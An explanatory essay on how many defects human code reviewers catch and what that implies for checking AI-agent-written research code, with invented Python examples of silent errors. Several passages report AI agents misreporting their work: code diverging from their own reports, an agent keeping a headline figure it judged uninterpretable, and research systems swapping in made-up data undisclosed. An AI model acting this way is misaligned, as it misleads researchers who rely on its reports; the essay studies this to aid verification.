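# How well human code review catches defects, and what that means for AI-written research code

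## Code review and the errors that matter in experiment code

In code review, a person other than the author reads a change to a program before anyone accepts or relies on it. A change is the set of lines the author adds, alters or removes in one submission. A defect is a fault that makes the code do something other than what its author intended. Since the 1970s, software engineers have measured how many defects reviewers find, mostly in product code such as operating systems, browsers and business software.

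Experiment code prepares data, trains or runs a model, and measures and reports the outcome for a research question. AI agents, which write, run and revise code over many steps with little supervision, produce a growing share of it. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding et al., 2026) cites reports from Anthropic and OpenAI that their researchers increasingly delegate running experiments but still judge for themselves which results to trust. To make that judgment, researchers need some way to check code they did not write, and the oldest way is to read it.

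### What happens in a review

On GitHub and similar platforms, reviewers examine a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a change into the shared copy of a program. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. The author edits a separate copy of the code, then opens the pull request with a title, a summary and, ideally, a link to the task behind the work. Automated checks build the program and run its tests. The author or a manager asks one or more colleagues to review, and each of them reads the changed lines and attaches comments or questions to particular places. The reviewer then leaves a plain comment, approves the change or requests changes, the three options listed in GitHub's *Pull request reviews*. If the reviewer requests changes, the author adds them to the same pull request and the reviewer looks again. This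 repeats until somebody merges the code or abandons it.

Google's process is similar. According to *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024), the author and reviewers exchange comments on successive snapshots of the files, and the code merges when no one has remaining objections and no automated analysis blocks it. One of the required approvals comes from another engineer, who confirms that the code does what its author claims. A reviewer can grant that approval without much reading. Kamalı and colleagues cite a study of five large projects in which 64.7% of pull requests went through review without a comment.

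Inspection is the formal kind of review that Michael Fagan introduced at IBM in 1976. A trained moderator led a small team that included the designer, coder and tester, each with a role. The members prepared alone, then met in person to go through the code with a checklist and log every defect. The code could not move on until someone had verified the repairs. A pull request has no meeting and no roles beyond author and reviewer, and nobody checks whether the reviewer prepared. It takes much less effort, which is why teams can do it for nearly every change. But inspection teams counted defects as they worked, while researchers studying pull requests have to sort the comments afterwards.

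### Detection rate

Someone who relies on a review needs to know its detection rate:

detection rate = defects found ÷ defects present

Counting the defects that reviewers find is easy, but nobody knows how many defects a real program contains, so the share they catch is hard to measure. Experimenters get around this by deliberately adding defects to the code, called seeded defects, and counting how many the reviewers find.

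Two handier figures often stand in for the detection rate, and both mislead. The number of comments is the easiest to collect, but most comments concern something else, such as naming or readability. In a study at Microsoft that Kamalı and colleagues cite, only 15% of review comments pointed to a possible defect. The other stand-in is the number of defects found per thousand lines, which mixes up the skill of the reviewer with the quality of the code:

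found per thousand lines = detection rate × defects present per thousand lines

Suppose an agent writes a 1,200-line experiment with 10 defects, and a reviewer finds 4 of them. The reviewer's detection rate is 40%, and they find 3.3 defects per thousand lines. If the agent had left 30 defects in the same 1,200 lines and the reviewer had found 6, they would have found 5 per thousand lines, which looks better, but their detection rate would have been only 20%.

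The detection rate doesn't measure whether a review caught the defects that change the result. If the 4 defects found in the invented example are a random draw from the 10, the chance that they include both of the result-changing ones is 28 in 210, or about 13%. So after a review that caught 40% of the defects, the reported result still has about an 87% chance of being wrong. The real chance of catching both is probably lower, because a defect that crashes the program is more likely to get attention than one that shifts a number by two points. The 20 hours matter because if checking takes longer than that, the agent no longer saves anyone time.

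### Why experiment code is harder to check

A silent error is a defect that lets a program finish normally but give a wrong result. Product code has silent errors too, but there are more ways to discover them. The developer of a payroll program knows what a payslip should show, the program runs every month, and employees complain when their pay is wrong.

Experiment code usually lacks the checks that expose faults in other software. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) points out that scientists often program to explore data or to simulate systems they cannot observe directly. They therefore do not already know what the correct result looks like, and an accuracy of 71% looks plausible to them even if the true figure is 64%. The code may run only once, for one table, so no later use on other data exposes the fault. Its only user may be the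 person who commissioned it, and readers of the paper see the number without running the program.

In *scicode-lint*, which describes a tool that scans scientific Python for methodological mistakes, Samsonau (2026) notes that the scientists who write most research code also rarely have access to expert review. Samsonau cites Soergel's estimate that the probability of a medium-sized bioinformatics analysis containing at least one error that changes its output is effectively 100%. This is an estimate, not a count of errors in real analyses, but documented cases are not hard to find. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), AI reviewers (systems that read code or research records and report suspected defects) raised problems in data-analysis reports that the human reviewers had not. One disease model ran without raising an error even though a variable that added up recoveries was treated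 in the rest of the analysis as a stand-in for new infections.

Evidence on agents points the same way. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 800 runs, in which eight combinations of model and supporting software each carried out 100 research tasks. Engineering faults, which include crashes and broken commands, made up 7.9% of the 12,712 failures. In 72.1% of runs, the code departed from the method described in the agent's report. The failures cover every stage of research, including writing, so 7.9% is not the share of coding defects that crash. An AI judge classified the failures, and its agreement with human experts on a sample of 50 runs was good but imperfect. Still, a reviewer who relies on error messages will miss most of what these agents got wrong.

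Agents sometimes have a right answer to check against and ignore it. Salunkhe and colleagues asked four agents to reproduce one published result from each of 100 machine-learning papers. The most common agent error, in 63 of 400 runs, was implementing the method without comparing any part of it with the paper's numbers. They left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of cost, so the rate for the strongest agents may be lower.

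### Five silent errors

Five kinds of silent error deserve a reviewer's particular attention, and two lines of invented Python are enough to show each.

Test data can leak into training. A test score should show how a model does on data it has never met, and these lines break that condition:

```python
scaled = (data - data.mean()) / data.std()
train, test = scaled[:8000], scaled[8000:]
```

The mean and the spread come from every row, including the test rows, so the training data carries information about the test set. Splitting first and computing both statistics from the training rows alone fixes this. This form of leakage often does little damage, but leakage can do a lot when, for example, scans of the same patient land on both sides of the split. Samsonau cites Kapoor and Narayanan, who counted 329 papers in 17 fields affected by leakage.

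A metric can cover the wrong subset of the data:

```python
answered = [r for r in results if r.answer is not None]
accuracy = sum(r.correct for r in answered) / len(answered)
```

Suppose a model faces 200 questions, answers 120 and gets 90 right. Code that counts only the answered questions reports 75% accuracy, but accuracy over the whole set is 45%. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, found a related error when they tested two systems that automate research from idea to paper. They had secretly flipped a known share of the test labels, which set a maximum for honest accuracy. One run reported 71% when the maximum was 70%, and its code used only part of the data. Another run replaced the data with data it had made up and reported 66%, which was below the maximum, so the score alone did not look wrong. Neither resulting paper disclosed the change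 of data.

The baseline, meaning the existing method against which researchers compare a new one, can be weaker than it should be:

```python
new_score = evaluate(train(new_model, epochs=50))
old_score = evaluate(train(old_model, epochs=2))
```

A comparison is unfair if the old model gets two passes through the training data and the new one gets fifty. Fei and colleagues describe a real case of unequal training, from a task on forecasting the load of heating and cooling systems. An agent reported that its simple model beat a neural network by 22.4%, but the network had barely trained. Its R² was 0.076, on a scale where 0 is no better than always predicting the average and 1 is perfect, and the agent had noted that values above 0.6 are typical. The agent wrote in its self-review that the headline finding was "uninterpretable", but left the 22.4% in the abstract. A human reviewer who read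 only the abstract and skimmed the code for mistakes would have found the arithmetic correct and could have missed the problem.

A setting may never take effect:

```python
parser.add_argument("--learning-rate", type=float)
optimizer = Adam(model.parameters())
```

The program accepts a learning rate (the size of the steps by which a model adjusts during training) but trains with the library's default. A researcher who tries five values gets five nearly identical results and may conclude that the method is robust to the learning rate. Samsonau found the same fault in the published code of a vocoder, a program that synthesises speech. It accepts an option for fixing the random state but never uses it, so the split of the data changes from run to run. This kind of defect is especially hard to see in review because it is a missing line, and a display of changed lines doesn't show lines that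 were never written.

Finally, a researcher or an agent can report only the result from the best random seed. The seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator, and it affects things like the initial state of a model and the order of the training data.

```python
scores = [run_experiment(seed=s) for s in range(10)]
print("accuracy:", max(scores))
```

If the ten scores are normally distributed around 70% with a standard deviation of one point, the best of them will average about 71.5%. A method that improves nothing would then appear to gain 1.5 points. Luo and colleagues found a similar bias in how both of their systems chose which experiments to report. The selection step had access to test scores and favoured candidates with strong ones, even when their training and validation results were poor.

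A reviewer can spot a call to `max` that picks the highest of several results. But if the agent ran the program ten times and kept one output, the selection appears only in the record of runs, which is often missing. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 runnable research systems and found that 83% came with released code, while 38% came with the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

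### How researchers check AI-written code now

O'Brien and colleagues have the most direct evidence on what scientists do with code from an AI tool. In a 2025 survey, 527 researchers who program each wrote about one recent task, how they used the tool, and how they decided that the output was acceptable. The team could classify 506 of these accounts. Many of those mention more than one check, so the shares reporting each check overlap.

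| Check that the respondent described | Accounts | Share of 506 |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the code | 267 | 52.8% |
| Looked at the output | 114 | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 98 | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 82 | 16.2% |
| Compared with a known result | 38 | 7.5% |
| Used automated tests | 14 | 2.8% |
| Had another person review it | 10 | 2.0% |

Running the code is a sensible way to check for crashes, but it catches almost no silent errors, and all five of the fragments above would run. Ten accounts mention code review by a second person, although a third of the respondents said they regularly use code review when programming. The first figure describes single episodes and the second describes a habit, but the gap suggests that people who have a review routine often leave AI-written snippets out of it. One respondent admitted that the longer and more complicated code gets, "the less I read it".

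The respondents also rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were in their own evaluation of the output. These ratings were not reliably related to the checks they described, and had no detectable correlation with the number of different checks (0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The ratings did correlate with confidence in the tool (0.33) and with confidence in doing the task alone (0.30). O'Brien and colleagues suggest that respondents may have left out checks they made, which would obscure any real relation, or that they may partly rely on trust in the tool instead of verifying its output. Their data can't show which explanation is right. Either way, a colleague's confidence in the code is weak evidence of what they did to check it.

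These are volunteers' recollections of single episodes, and nearly all the volunteers were in the United States, most of them at universities. The counts are best read as lower bounds on what people did. The responses date from July and August 2025, when most respondents were not using agents. ChatGPT was named as the main tool by 61.7%, and Claude Code, which works as an agent, by 1.4%. Most respondents had asked for a plot, a data merge or a bug fix, which take little enough code to read at a glance. The survey could not show whether anyone reads 1,200 lines with even that much care.

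## What share of defects reviewers find, and which kinds

The survey by O'Brien and colleagues can't show how many defects scientists catch when they read AI-written code. Measuring that requires knowing how many defects the code contained, and researchers have two ways of finding out. Some add the defects that turn up later, in testing and use, to the ones reviewers found, and treat the sum as the total. Others give reviewers a program whose defects they have already listed. The first method lets researchers study real projects, but its total leaves out defects that nobody ever noticed, so the detection rate comes out too high. The second gives a firm total, but usually for a small program.

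### IBM's inspections

The highest figure comes from the 1976 article that introduced inspection, Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*. Its main example is a COBOL program that two people wrote at the insurer Aetna in 1975, with eight modules and 4,439 statements, not counting comments. Teams of three to five people inspected the design before coding began and the code before testing began. The two inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements. Unit testing and preparation for the acceptance test found 8 more per thousand, and the acceptance test and six months of use found none. The inspections therefore caught 38 of every 46 errors found, or 82%, a rate Fagan calls "error detection efficiency".

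This is an upper limit, because the 46 errors exclude any that six months of use did not expose. It also combines the results of two inspections, one of the design and one of the code. If both were equally good at finding the errors in front of them, the code inspection caught between 58% and 82%. The low end assumes that every error was already in the design, since two passes that each miss 42% leave 18%. The high end assumes that every error entered during coding, so only the code inspection could catch it. In Fagan's other case, from IBM's systems programming, the two inspections together found about two thirds of all errors reported during development, and he notes that each alone must have found less. The same assumption gives a range of 42% to 67% for the code inspection.

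The 82% also depends on what the teams counted as an error. In an excerpt from a sample inspection report, Fagan marks a calculation that uses the wrong variable as major and a request for a longer explanatory comment as minor. If the teams counted entries like the second, part of the 82% concerns documentation. For the Aetna project, Fagan also cites an IBM marketing newsletter, which was unlikely to feature a typical case.

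The formal structure of an inspection seems to help. In another IBM comparison, inspected code showed 38% fewer errors per thousand lines in later testing than code reviewed in walk-throughs. In a walk-through, the author leads colleagues through the work, without a trained moderator or assigned roles. A pull request lacks those too, so the 82% figure comes from a much more demanding procedure than a colleague's approval on GitHub and shouldn't be used to describe one.

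### Experiments with a list of known faults

Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, tested how many known faults 74 people could find in four programs. Thirty-two were professional programmers at NASA and one of its contractors, with an average of ten years' experience, and 42 were advanced students at the University of Maryland. The programs were 145 to 365 lines long and contained 34 faults in total. In two of them, every fault was a mistake by the original programmer. The other two had a mix of real mistakes and faults that the experimenters had planted. The experimenters also removed all comments, which made the programs harder to read.

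Each person used three techniques, each on a different program:

- In functional testing, they worked out test cases from the specification, ran the program and compared its behaviour with the specification.
- In structural testing, they wrote tests that together executed every statement, and then compared the output with the specification.
- In code reading, they never ran the program. They used a method called stepwise abstraction, in which the reader works out what each small piece of code does, combines the pieces into a description of the whole, and compares that description with the specification.

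The invented accuracy fragment from the previous section shows how stepwise abstraction works. The first line keeps only the results that have an answer, and the second divides the number of correct results by the number kept, so together they compute accuracy on answered questions. If the specification requires accuracy on all 200 questions, comparing it with this description reveals the defect, even though neither line looks wrong.

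The professionals found 49.8% of the faults on average, over all three techniques. They spent about 2.75 hours on each program. Their results differed a great deal from program to program:

| Program | Lines | Faults | Average found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routines for handling lists of numbers | 147 | 7 | 5.22 | 75% |
| Text formatter | 169 | 9 | 4.19 | 47% |
| Bibliography database | 365 | 12 | 3.41 | 28% |

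Reviewers found the smallest share of faults in the longest program, but that program also contained different kinds of faults, so the table doesn't show that length was the cause. The same people found three quarters of the faults in one program and little more than a quarter in another, so "reviewers find half" is an average of widely varying rates.

The professionals found about 60% of the faults by reading code, 50% by functional testing and 39% by structural testing. Reading also led them to more faults per hour (Basili and Selby's "fault detection rate"), 3.3 against 1.8 for either kind of testing. They had a four-hour tutorial beforehand, and most of their previous experience was with functional testing. Among the students, reading and functional testing did equally well in the larger group, and no technique stood out in the smaller one. Across all 74 participants, readers found 54%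 of the faults.

Individuals varied even more than techniques. On a single program, the share of faults that professionals found ranged from none to all, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. Experience explained little of this variation, as years of professional work had a correlation of only 0.22 with the number of faults found. People who spent longer on a program did not find more faults, but they chose when to stop and may have taken longer because the code was harder. Choosing a senior colleague to check an agent's experiment therefore improves the odds of catching defects only slightly.

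*Repeatable Software Engineering Experiments for Comparing Defect-Detection Techniques* (Lott and Rombach, 1996) compares this experiment with two earlier ones and a later replication by Kamsties and Lott.

| Experiment | People | Code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hetzel, 1976 | 39 students and professionals | Three programs of 64 to 170 statements | Testers did better than readers; people noticed about half of the failures that their tests produced |
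| Myers, 1978 | 59 IBM developers | One program of 63 statements with 15 faults | No clear difference between techniques; people located about a third of the faults |
| Kamsties and Lott, 1995 | 27 students, then 23 | Three C programs of 260 to 282 lines, with 11 to 14 faults each in the second run | No clear difference between techniques in failures observed; people detected about half of the defects |

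Kamsties and Lott knew their totals because they had seeded the defects. Unlike Basili and Selby, they also asked people who noticed that something was wrong to locate the fault in the code. Code readers took a long time to find a discrepancy but very little time to locate its cause. Functional testers noticed failures fastest and were still the fastest overall after searching the code for the causes.

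These experiments disagree about whether reading beats testing. Technique is one plausible reason, since Myers's reviewers used an ad hoc method while Basili and Selby's readers followed a procedure. But Hetzel's readers also had a method, which was to build up a description of the program from its parts, and they still did worse than the testers. The experiments agree much better on the share of faults found, which ranges from a third to a little over half in programs of at most a few hundred lines. The readers had a correct specification and knew they were being measured. A reviewer fitting a 1,200-line change into a busy workday usually has neither advantage.

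People who want a single number often say that reviews catch 60% of defects. The figure comes from Boehm and Basili's *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, a short summary from 2001, and *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) cites it as the share of product defects caught. It falls between Fagan's figures and the experimental averages, and matches the result for professional code readers. But a one-line summary leaves out how defects were defined and how the total was determined, and both affect the percentage. The figure is reasonable for planning a careful review of ordinary software, and a poor basis for deciding whether a particular review was good enough.

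### Which faults readers notice

Basili and Selby also sorted the faults by type, which helps to judge how far their result applies to experiment code. Many were silent errors in the sense used here. The plotting program left out every point with a negative y-value and misplaced some of the others, but still drew a tidy graph. Analysis scripts that drop rows fail in a similar way. The database program gave wrong results when two updates concerned the same record.

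| Type of fault | Code reading | Functional testing |
|---|---|---|
| Computation, such as a wrong operator | 71% | 64% |
| Interface, such as a wrong assumption about what another routine returns | 47% | 31% |
| Control, such as a wrong condition in an if-statement | 43% | 67% |

These are averages over all 74 people. The differences between reading and testing are statistically reliable for interface and control faults, but not for computation faults. Interface faults matter a lot in experiment code, where separate routines load the data, split it and score the model, and each relies on the others' output. Readers found more of these faults than testers did, but still missed more than half.

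Code readers found omissions about as often as they found faults in code that was present but wrong (about 56% and 54%). An omission is something the programmer forgot to write, such as the code that passes the learning rate to the optimizer. The readers described what the program did and compared it with what it should do, which exposes omissions, instead of looking for suspicious lines. The two rates are imprecise because there were only ten omission faults and the results varied widely. Fagan's data also suggest that reviewers can find missing code. About half of the errors that the Aetna inspections found were logic errors, and most of those were omissions.

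Testers had a different weakness. Their tests produced visibly wrong output for about 68% of the faults, but the testers noticed only 70% of those faults, even though they had the specification. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, the two checks that scientists mentioned most were running the code and looking at its output. A scientist who does not know what the answer should be will probably miss more than these testers did.

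Code readers also judged their own results more accurately than functional testers did. When Basili and Selby asked the professionals what share of the faults they had found, the average estimate was 75%, but the true figure was 50%. The code readers' estimates followed their actual results closely (a correlation of 0.79), while the functional testers' estimates were unrelated to theirs. In *Evolving and Packaging Reading Technologies*, Basili (1997) recalls that code readers thought they had found about half the faults and were right, while functional testers thought they had found nearly all and were wrong. More than 90% of participants still believed that functional testing had worked best.

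A checker can therefore ask how a colleague reviewed the code. The colleague's estimate of what they missed is useful if they read the code closely enough to describe what each part does, but of little use if they only ran it a few times and it looked fine.

### From the experiment to daily work

After the experiment, NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory made code reading part of its normal process. It kept records of its projects' usual defect counts, so it could see what changed. According to Basili, reading had very little effect on the number of defects, which surprised the researchers.

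They suspected programmers read carelessly because they expected testing to catch whatever they missed. A further experiment supported this, as people who knew they could not test afterwards read more effectively than people who knew they could. Basili also thought the laboratory had scheduled reviews without making sure people used a definite reading technique. Both explanations apply to a reviewer who assumes the agent has already run its own tests.

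The laboratory then tried Cleanroom, a way of working in which developers may not test their own code and have to rely on reading it. On the first project, a system of 40,000 lines, the failure rate during testing was 25% lower than the laboratory's usual rate. It is unclear how much of the drop came from reading, because several things changed at once on this one project. Developers spent about half of their coding time reading, against a normal 10%, two people read all of the code, a separate team did the testing, and everyone had new training. The second project reduced errors but was less productive than the first, the third did worse than either on both errors and productivity, and the fourth did very well. The third project was also four times the size of the first, and a contractor did the work off site.

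The Cleanroom figures show an association between heavy reading and fewer failures, but the effect of the reading can't be separated from other factors. Comparing the well-reviewed parts of a program with the neglected parts has the same problem, because teams don't choose what to review closely at random. They may review a component closely because it is already giving trouble, which makes review look useless, or because their best people work on it, which makes review look better than it is. Controlled experiments avoid this problem, but they use small programs and artificial conditions.

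### What ordinary reviews turn up

Most of what reviewers write in everyday work is not about wrong behaviour. Mäntylä and Lassenius observed and recorded nine review meetings at a company that makes engineering-design software, and classified the 388 defects found. They also classified 371 defects from 23 reviews by students. They counted as a defect anything the review team agreed fell short of good quality, and separated functional defects, which can make the program fail when it runs, from evolvability defects, which make the code harder to understand or change.

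About 20% of the findings in the company and 13% of those in the student reviews were functional defects. More than 70% in both settings concerned evolvability, and the rest were false alarms. The evolvability findings were mostly about structure, such as functionality that belonged in another module, and about names and comments. About a tenth of these findings concerned layout. One of the two researchers classified the defects, and the other classified 95 of them separately and agreed on 82% of those.

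Formal inspections give similar proportions. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite a study by Siy and Votta of 130 inspection sessions, in which 18% of the findings were functional defects, 60% concerned evolvability and 22% were false alarms. The developers whose review meetings Mäntylä and Lassenius observed had tried out their code beforehand, which removes some functional defects. A low share of functional defects may therefore partly reflect decent testing.

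Finding evolvability defects is worthwhile in long-lived software. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite experiments in which changes and repairs took 28% to 36% longer in a badly structured version of the same system. They add that it makes little sense to look for such defects in software that nobody will develop further, which describes much experiment code. If a script will produce one table and then be archived, most of the comments in a typical review won't improve the result. They still help if someone else has to check or reuse the code, because it is hard to tell what a badly named variable is doing.

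Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford reported the same pattern at Microsoft in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (2015). They found that about 15% of review comments pointed to a possible defect, the figure quoted from Kamalı and colleagues in the previous section, and that at least half concerned long-term maintainability. They concluded that reviews often miss the functional problems that should stop a change, and that companies should be more selective about when they require reviews.

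The title overstates what the number shows. *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, an undated reply on the software development blog Entropic Thoughts, objects that the share of comments about defects doesn't measure the share of defects that reviewers catch. Suppose a reviewer leaves 40 comments and 6 of them, or 15%, point to real defects. The reviewer caught 60% of the defects if the code contained 10, but only 10% if it contained 60. Adding ten comments about spelling would lower the 15% without changing how many defects the reviewer caught.

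The objection is right, although the blog's example is slightly off. The writer supposes that each review has four comments and concludes that more than half of reviews would include a comment about a defect. If each comment independently has a 15% chance of being about a defect, the share is 1 − 0.85⁴, or 48%. In the meetings that Mäntylä and Lassenius observed, 20% of the 388 findings were functional defects, which is close to 80 in total, or eight or nine per meeting. Reviewers who mostly discuss structure and naming can therefore still find many bugs. Nobody knows how many they missed, because neither Microsoft nor the engineering company had a list of all the defects in the code.

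Czerwonka and colleagues also found that when reviewers had never seen a part of the code before, the programmers who wrote the changes judged only 33% of the reviewers' comments useful. The share rose to about 67% by the third review of the same part, and reached the project's long-term average by the fourth. This matters for experiment code because a person who checks a one-off experiment is always reviewing it for the first time. However, a useful comment doesn't necessarily identify a defect, and reviewers who return to the same code may differ from those who don't.

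### Which silent errors a reader can see

In the code-reading experiments, participants had a specification to consult. Research code often has none, or has only the researcher's request and the agent's later report. A competent reader can recognise some of the five silent errors from the code alone, but needs to know what the experiment was for to recognise the others.

| Silent error | What the code shows | What else the reader has to know |
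|---|---|---|
| Test data leaks into training through scaling | Statistics computed from all rows, before the split | Nothing about this project |
| A setting never takes effect | An option that no later line uses | Nothing about this project |
| The metric covers the wrong subset | A filter that removes unanswered questions | Which questions the reported accuracy should cover |
| The baseline is too weak | 2 epochs for one model and 50 for the other | How much training the old method normally gets |
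| The report gives only the best seed | A call to `max`, if the selection happens in the code | Whether the report presents the number as a typical run |

Scaling data before splitting it is wrong in nearly every experiment that claims to test on unseen data, so a reviewer who knows the rule needs no further information to recognize the defect. A reviewer can also find an unused setting, but only by tracing each option to the place where it should take effect, which is tedious work that software does well.

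Whether the other three are defects depends on what the author intended. Accuracy on answered questions is a legitimate measure if it is labeled that way in the report. Two epochs may be fair for a model that has already been trained elsewhere, and reporting the best of ten seeds is honest if the result is labeled "best of ten". A reader who has only the code has no grounds for objecting to any of these choices. A reader who also has the report can check the code against it, which is worth doing because Fei and colleagues often found that agents' code departed from the method in the agents' reports. But if the report accurately describes an unfair baseline, the code will match it, and only someone who knows the field will catch the problem.

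Each of these errors also has a version that is not visible in the code. If scans of the same patient fall on both sides of the split, the splitting code may look normal, and the reader has to know that the rows are not independent. A baseline can get its full 50 epochs with a learning rate that suits only the new model. Reading the code won't catch these errors, however careful the reader, unless something outside the code prompts the reader to look for them.

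The experimental averages are therefore a fair guide to how often reviewers find errors that are visible in the code itself or when the code is compared with a good specification. They overestimate how often reviewers find other errors.

### What one reviewer leaves behind

Suppose one person reviews the agent's experiment from the invented example, which has 10 defects, including 2 that change the result. At a detection rate of 50%, the reviewer finds 5 defects on average, which most people would consider a successful review.

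Let p be the detection rate, and suppose that catching one defect makes the reviewer neither more nor less likely to catch the other. The reviewer then catches both of the result-changing defects with probability p × p, and

chance that at least one survives = 1 − p²

At 50% this is 1 − 0.25, or 75%. At 80% it is 1 − 0.64, or 36%.

| Detection rate | A measurement close to it | Chance that at least one of the 2 survives |
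|---|---|---|
| 28% | Basili and Selby's professionals on the database program | 92% |
| 50% | The same professionals, averaged over their three programs | 75% |
| 60% | Boehm and Basili's summary figure | 64% |
| 80% | Fagan's design and code inspections together at Aetna | 36% |
| 95% | None of the studies above | 10% |

If a piece of code has two defects that matter, a single reviewer would need to catch about 95% of defects to cut the chance of missing at least one to one in ten. That is far above any average in these studies. With k such defects, the chance is 1 − pᵏ, where p is the share of defects the reviewer catches. At a 50% catch rate, going from two defects to three raises that chance from 75% to 88%.

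Catching one defect is not quite independent of catching the other, because some reviewers are better than others and everyone has bad days. A strong reviewer tends to catch both defects and a weak one neither, so the chance of catching both is somewhat higher than the formula gives. Detection rates among Basili and Selby's professionals had a standard deviation of 27 points. If that spread came entirely from real differences in performance, the chance that at least one defect survives at an average detection rate of 50% would fall from 75% to about 68%. Part of the spread is luck, so the true correction is smaller.

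Uncertainty about p matters much more. The 2 defects that change the result are silent by definition, and they may well be the kind a reviewer can recognize only by knowing what the code was meant to do. If one of them shows in the code and the other doesn't, and the reviewer has a 70% chance of catching the first and a 30% chance of catching the second, the chance that at least one gets through is 79%, although the average catch rate is still 50%.

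Fagan suggests using the detection rate to estimate how many errors remain. If inspections usually find 50% of the errors and one of them has found 10 in a module, then about 10 remain. By the same reasoning, the researcher in the example can estimate that 5 defects found means about 5 left. This method works tolerably for a team that has measured its own rate over many similar modules, but badly for a single review of unfamiliar code, because nobody knows whether that review caught 75% of the defects or 28%. Five defects found would leave about 2 in the first case and about 13 in the second.

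## How much code to read at once, for how long and in what order

A single reviewer will probably miss at least one of the two result-changing defects in the invented experiment. Reviewers can't become more skilled in an afternoon, but they can choose how many lines to read in one sitting, how fast to read, when to stop, which file to open first and what to look for. Software teams have rules of thumb for most of these choices, and many of these rules come from a study at Cisco.

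### The Cisco study

Over ten months ending in May 2006, 50 Cisco developers reviewed every change to a teleconferencing product before it entered the shared code. They used a review tool made by the company SmartBear, which then analysed the records. Its summary, AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, covers about 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines. SmartBear advises reviewers to:

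- read no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time
- read no faster than 300 to 500 lines an hour
- stop after 60 to 90 minutes.

The advice on size and speed comes from charts of defect density, the number of defects reviewers found per thousand lines. Density fell sharply once a review covered more than 200 lines, and it also fell as reviewers went faster. According to notes on the full study on the blog mikeconley.ca, density was below average in 87% of the reviews that went faster than 450 lines an hour.

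SmartBear uses density to measure how well the reviewer did, but density also depends on how many defects the code contained, which nobody knew for Cisco's code. Suppose one change adds 200 lines of new logic with 10 defects, and another adds the same 200 lines and also renames a function in 800 others. A reviewer who finds 5 defects in each catches 50% both times, but the density falls from 25 per thousand lines to 5. Cisco's average review covered 1,280 lines, more than three times the recommended maximum. A few very large uploads of copied or generated code could produce that average, and such code would probably have few defects per line.

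Another problem with the speed chart is that defects slow reviewers down. A reviewer who spots one has to understand it, describe it and perhaps argue about it. According to the notes at mikeconley.ca, reviewers also found defects at a roughly constant rate per hour, which SmartBear puts at about 15. At that rate, someone who reads 200 lines an hour finds 75 defects per thousand lines, and someone who reads 1,000 lines an hour finds 15. The curve would slope downwards whether slow reading exposed more defects or defects caused the slow reading.

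Cisco's "defects" also include much more than wrong behaviour. The developers' own defect logs were unreliable, so the analysts read the discussions from 300 randomly chosen reviews and counted as a defect every code change that would not have happened without the review. If Cisco's reviews resembled the meetings that Mäntylä and Lassenius observed, the charts mostly track comments about structure and naming.

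SmartBear calculated its time limit instead of measuring it. It divided a maximum of 400 lines by a maximum speed of 400 lines an hour and got one hour. It then noted that concentration generally drops after 60 to 90 minutes, and counted this agreement in favour of the study's credibility. Its stricter limit of 200 lines would have given half an hour.

SmartBear also had a commercial interest, because it sold a code review tool. Its founder, Jason Cohen, whose book contains the full study, contrasted reviews in the tool with formal inspections that need meetings and printouts in an interview with Dr. Dobb's. That doesn't make the advice wrong, and reading less code more slowly seems sensible, but the study can't show that detection drops at 400 lines or at any other particular number.

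### Size and speed when the defects are known

Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019), in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, ran an experiment that avoids the main weakness of the Cisco data. They took three changes to an open-source text editor, added defects to the few already there, and asked 50 people, nearly all professional developers, to find errors in how the code behaved. None had worked on the editor. Everyone reviewed the small change first, then the two large ones, A and B, in random order. The speeds below are calculated from the average times.

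| Change | Lines shown | Defects | Average time | Lines per hour | Share of defects found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 31 | 3 | 8.5 minutes | 220 | 59% |
| Large A | 490 | 9 | 23.9 minutes | 1,230 | 35% |
| Large B | 233 | 10 | 26.9 minutes | 520 | 35% |

The three changes contained different defects, so Baum and colleagues also compared how often reviewers found one kind of defect that occurred in two of them, a call with its arguments in the wrong order. In the small change, 38 of the 50 reviewers (76%) found it. Change A contained two such calls, and of the 25 people who reviewed A before B, 9 (36%) found one and 8 (32%) found the other.

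This is much better evidence than Cisco's that people find a smaller share of the defects in a larger change. It doesn't support a boundary between 200 and 400 lines, though, because change B is near the bottom of that range and reviewers still missed almost two thirds of its defects. They did better on 31 lines, but a 1,200-line experiment would have to be split into 39 pieces of that size, and they could not all be self-contained.

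Lines are also a poor measure of how much work a review involves. Change A had twice as many lines as change B, but much of A was code that had only been moved, and B had more complicated logic. Reviewers read A at more than 1,200 lines an hour and found the same share of defects as they did in B, although SmartBear says that above 1,000 lines an hour a reviewer probably "isn't actually looking at the code at all".

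The reason reviewers did worse on the larger changes is unclear. If those changes had overloaded working memory, which holds information briefly while a person uses it, reviewers with less working memory should have had a bigger drop in performance. Baum and colleagues looked for that pattern and did not find it. Reviewers may have put in less effort per line when they saw how much there was to review.

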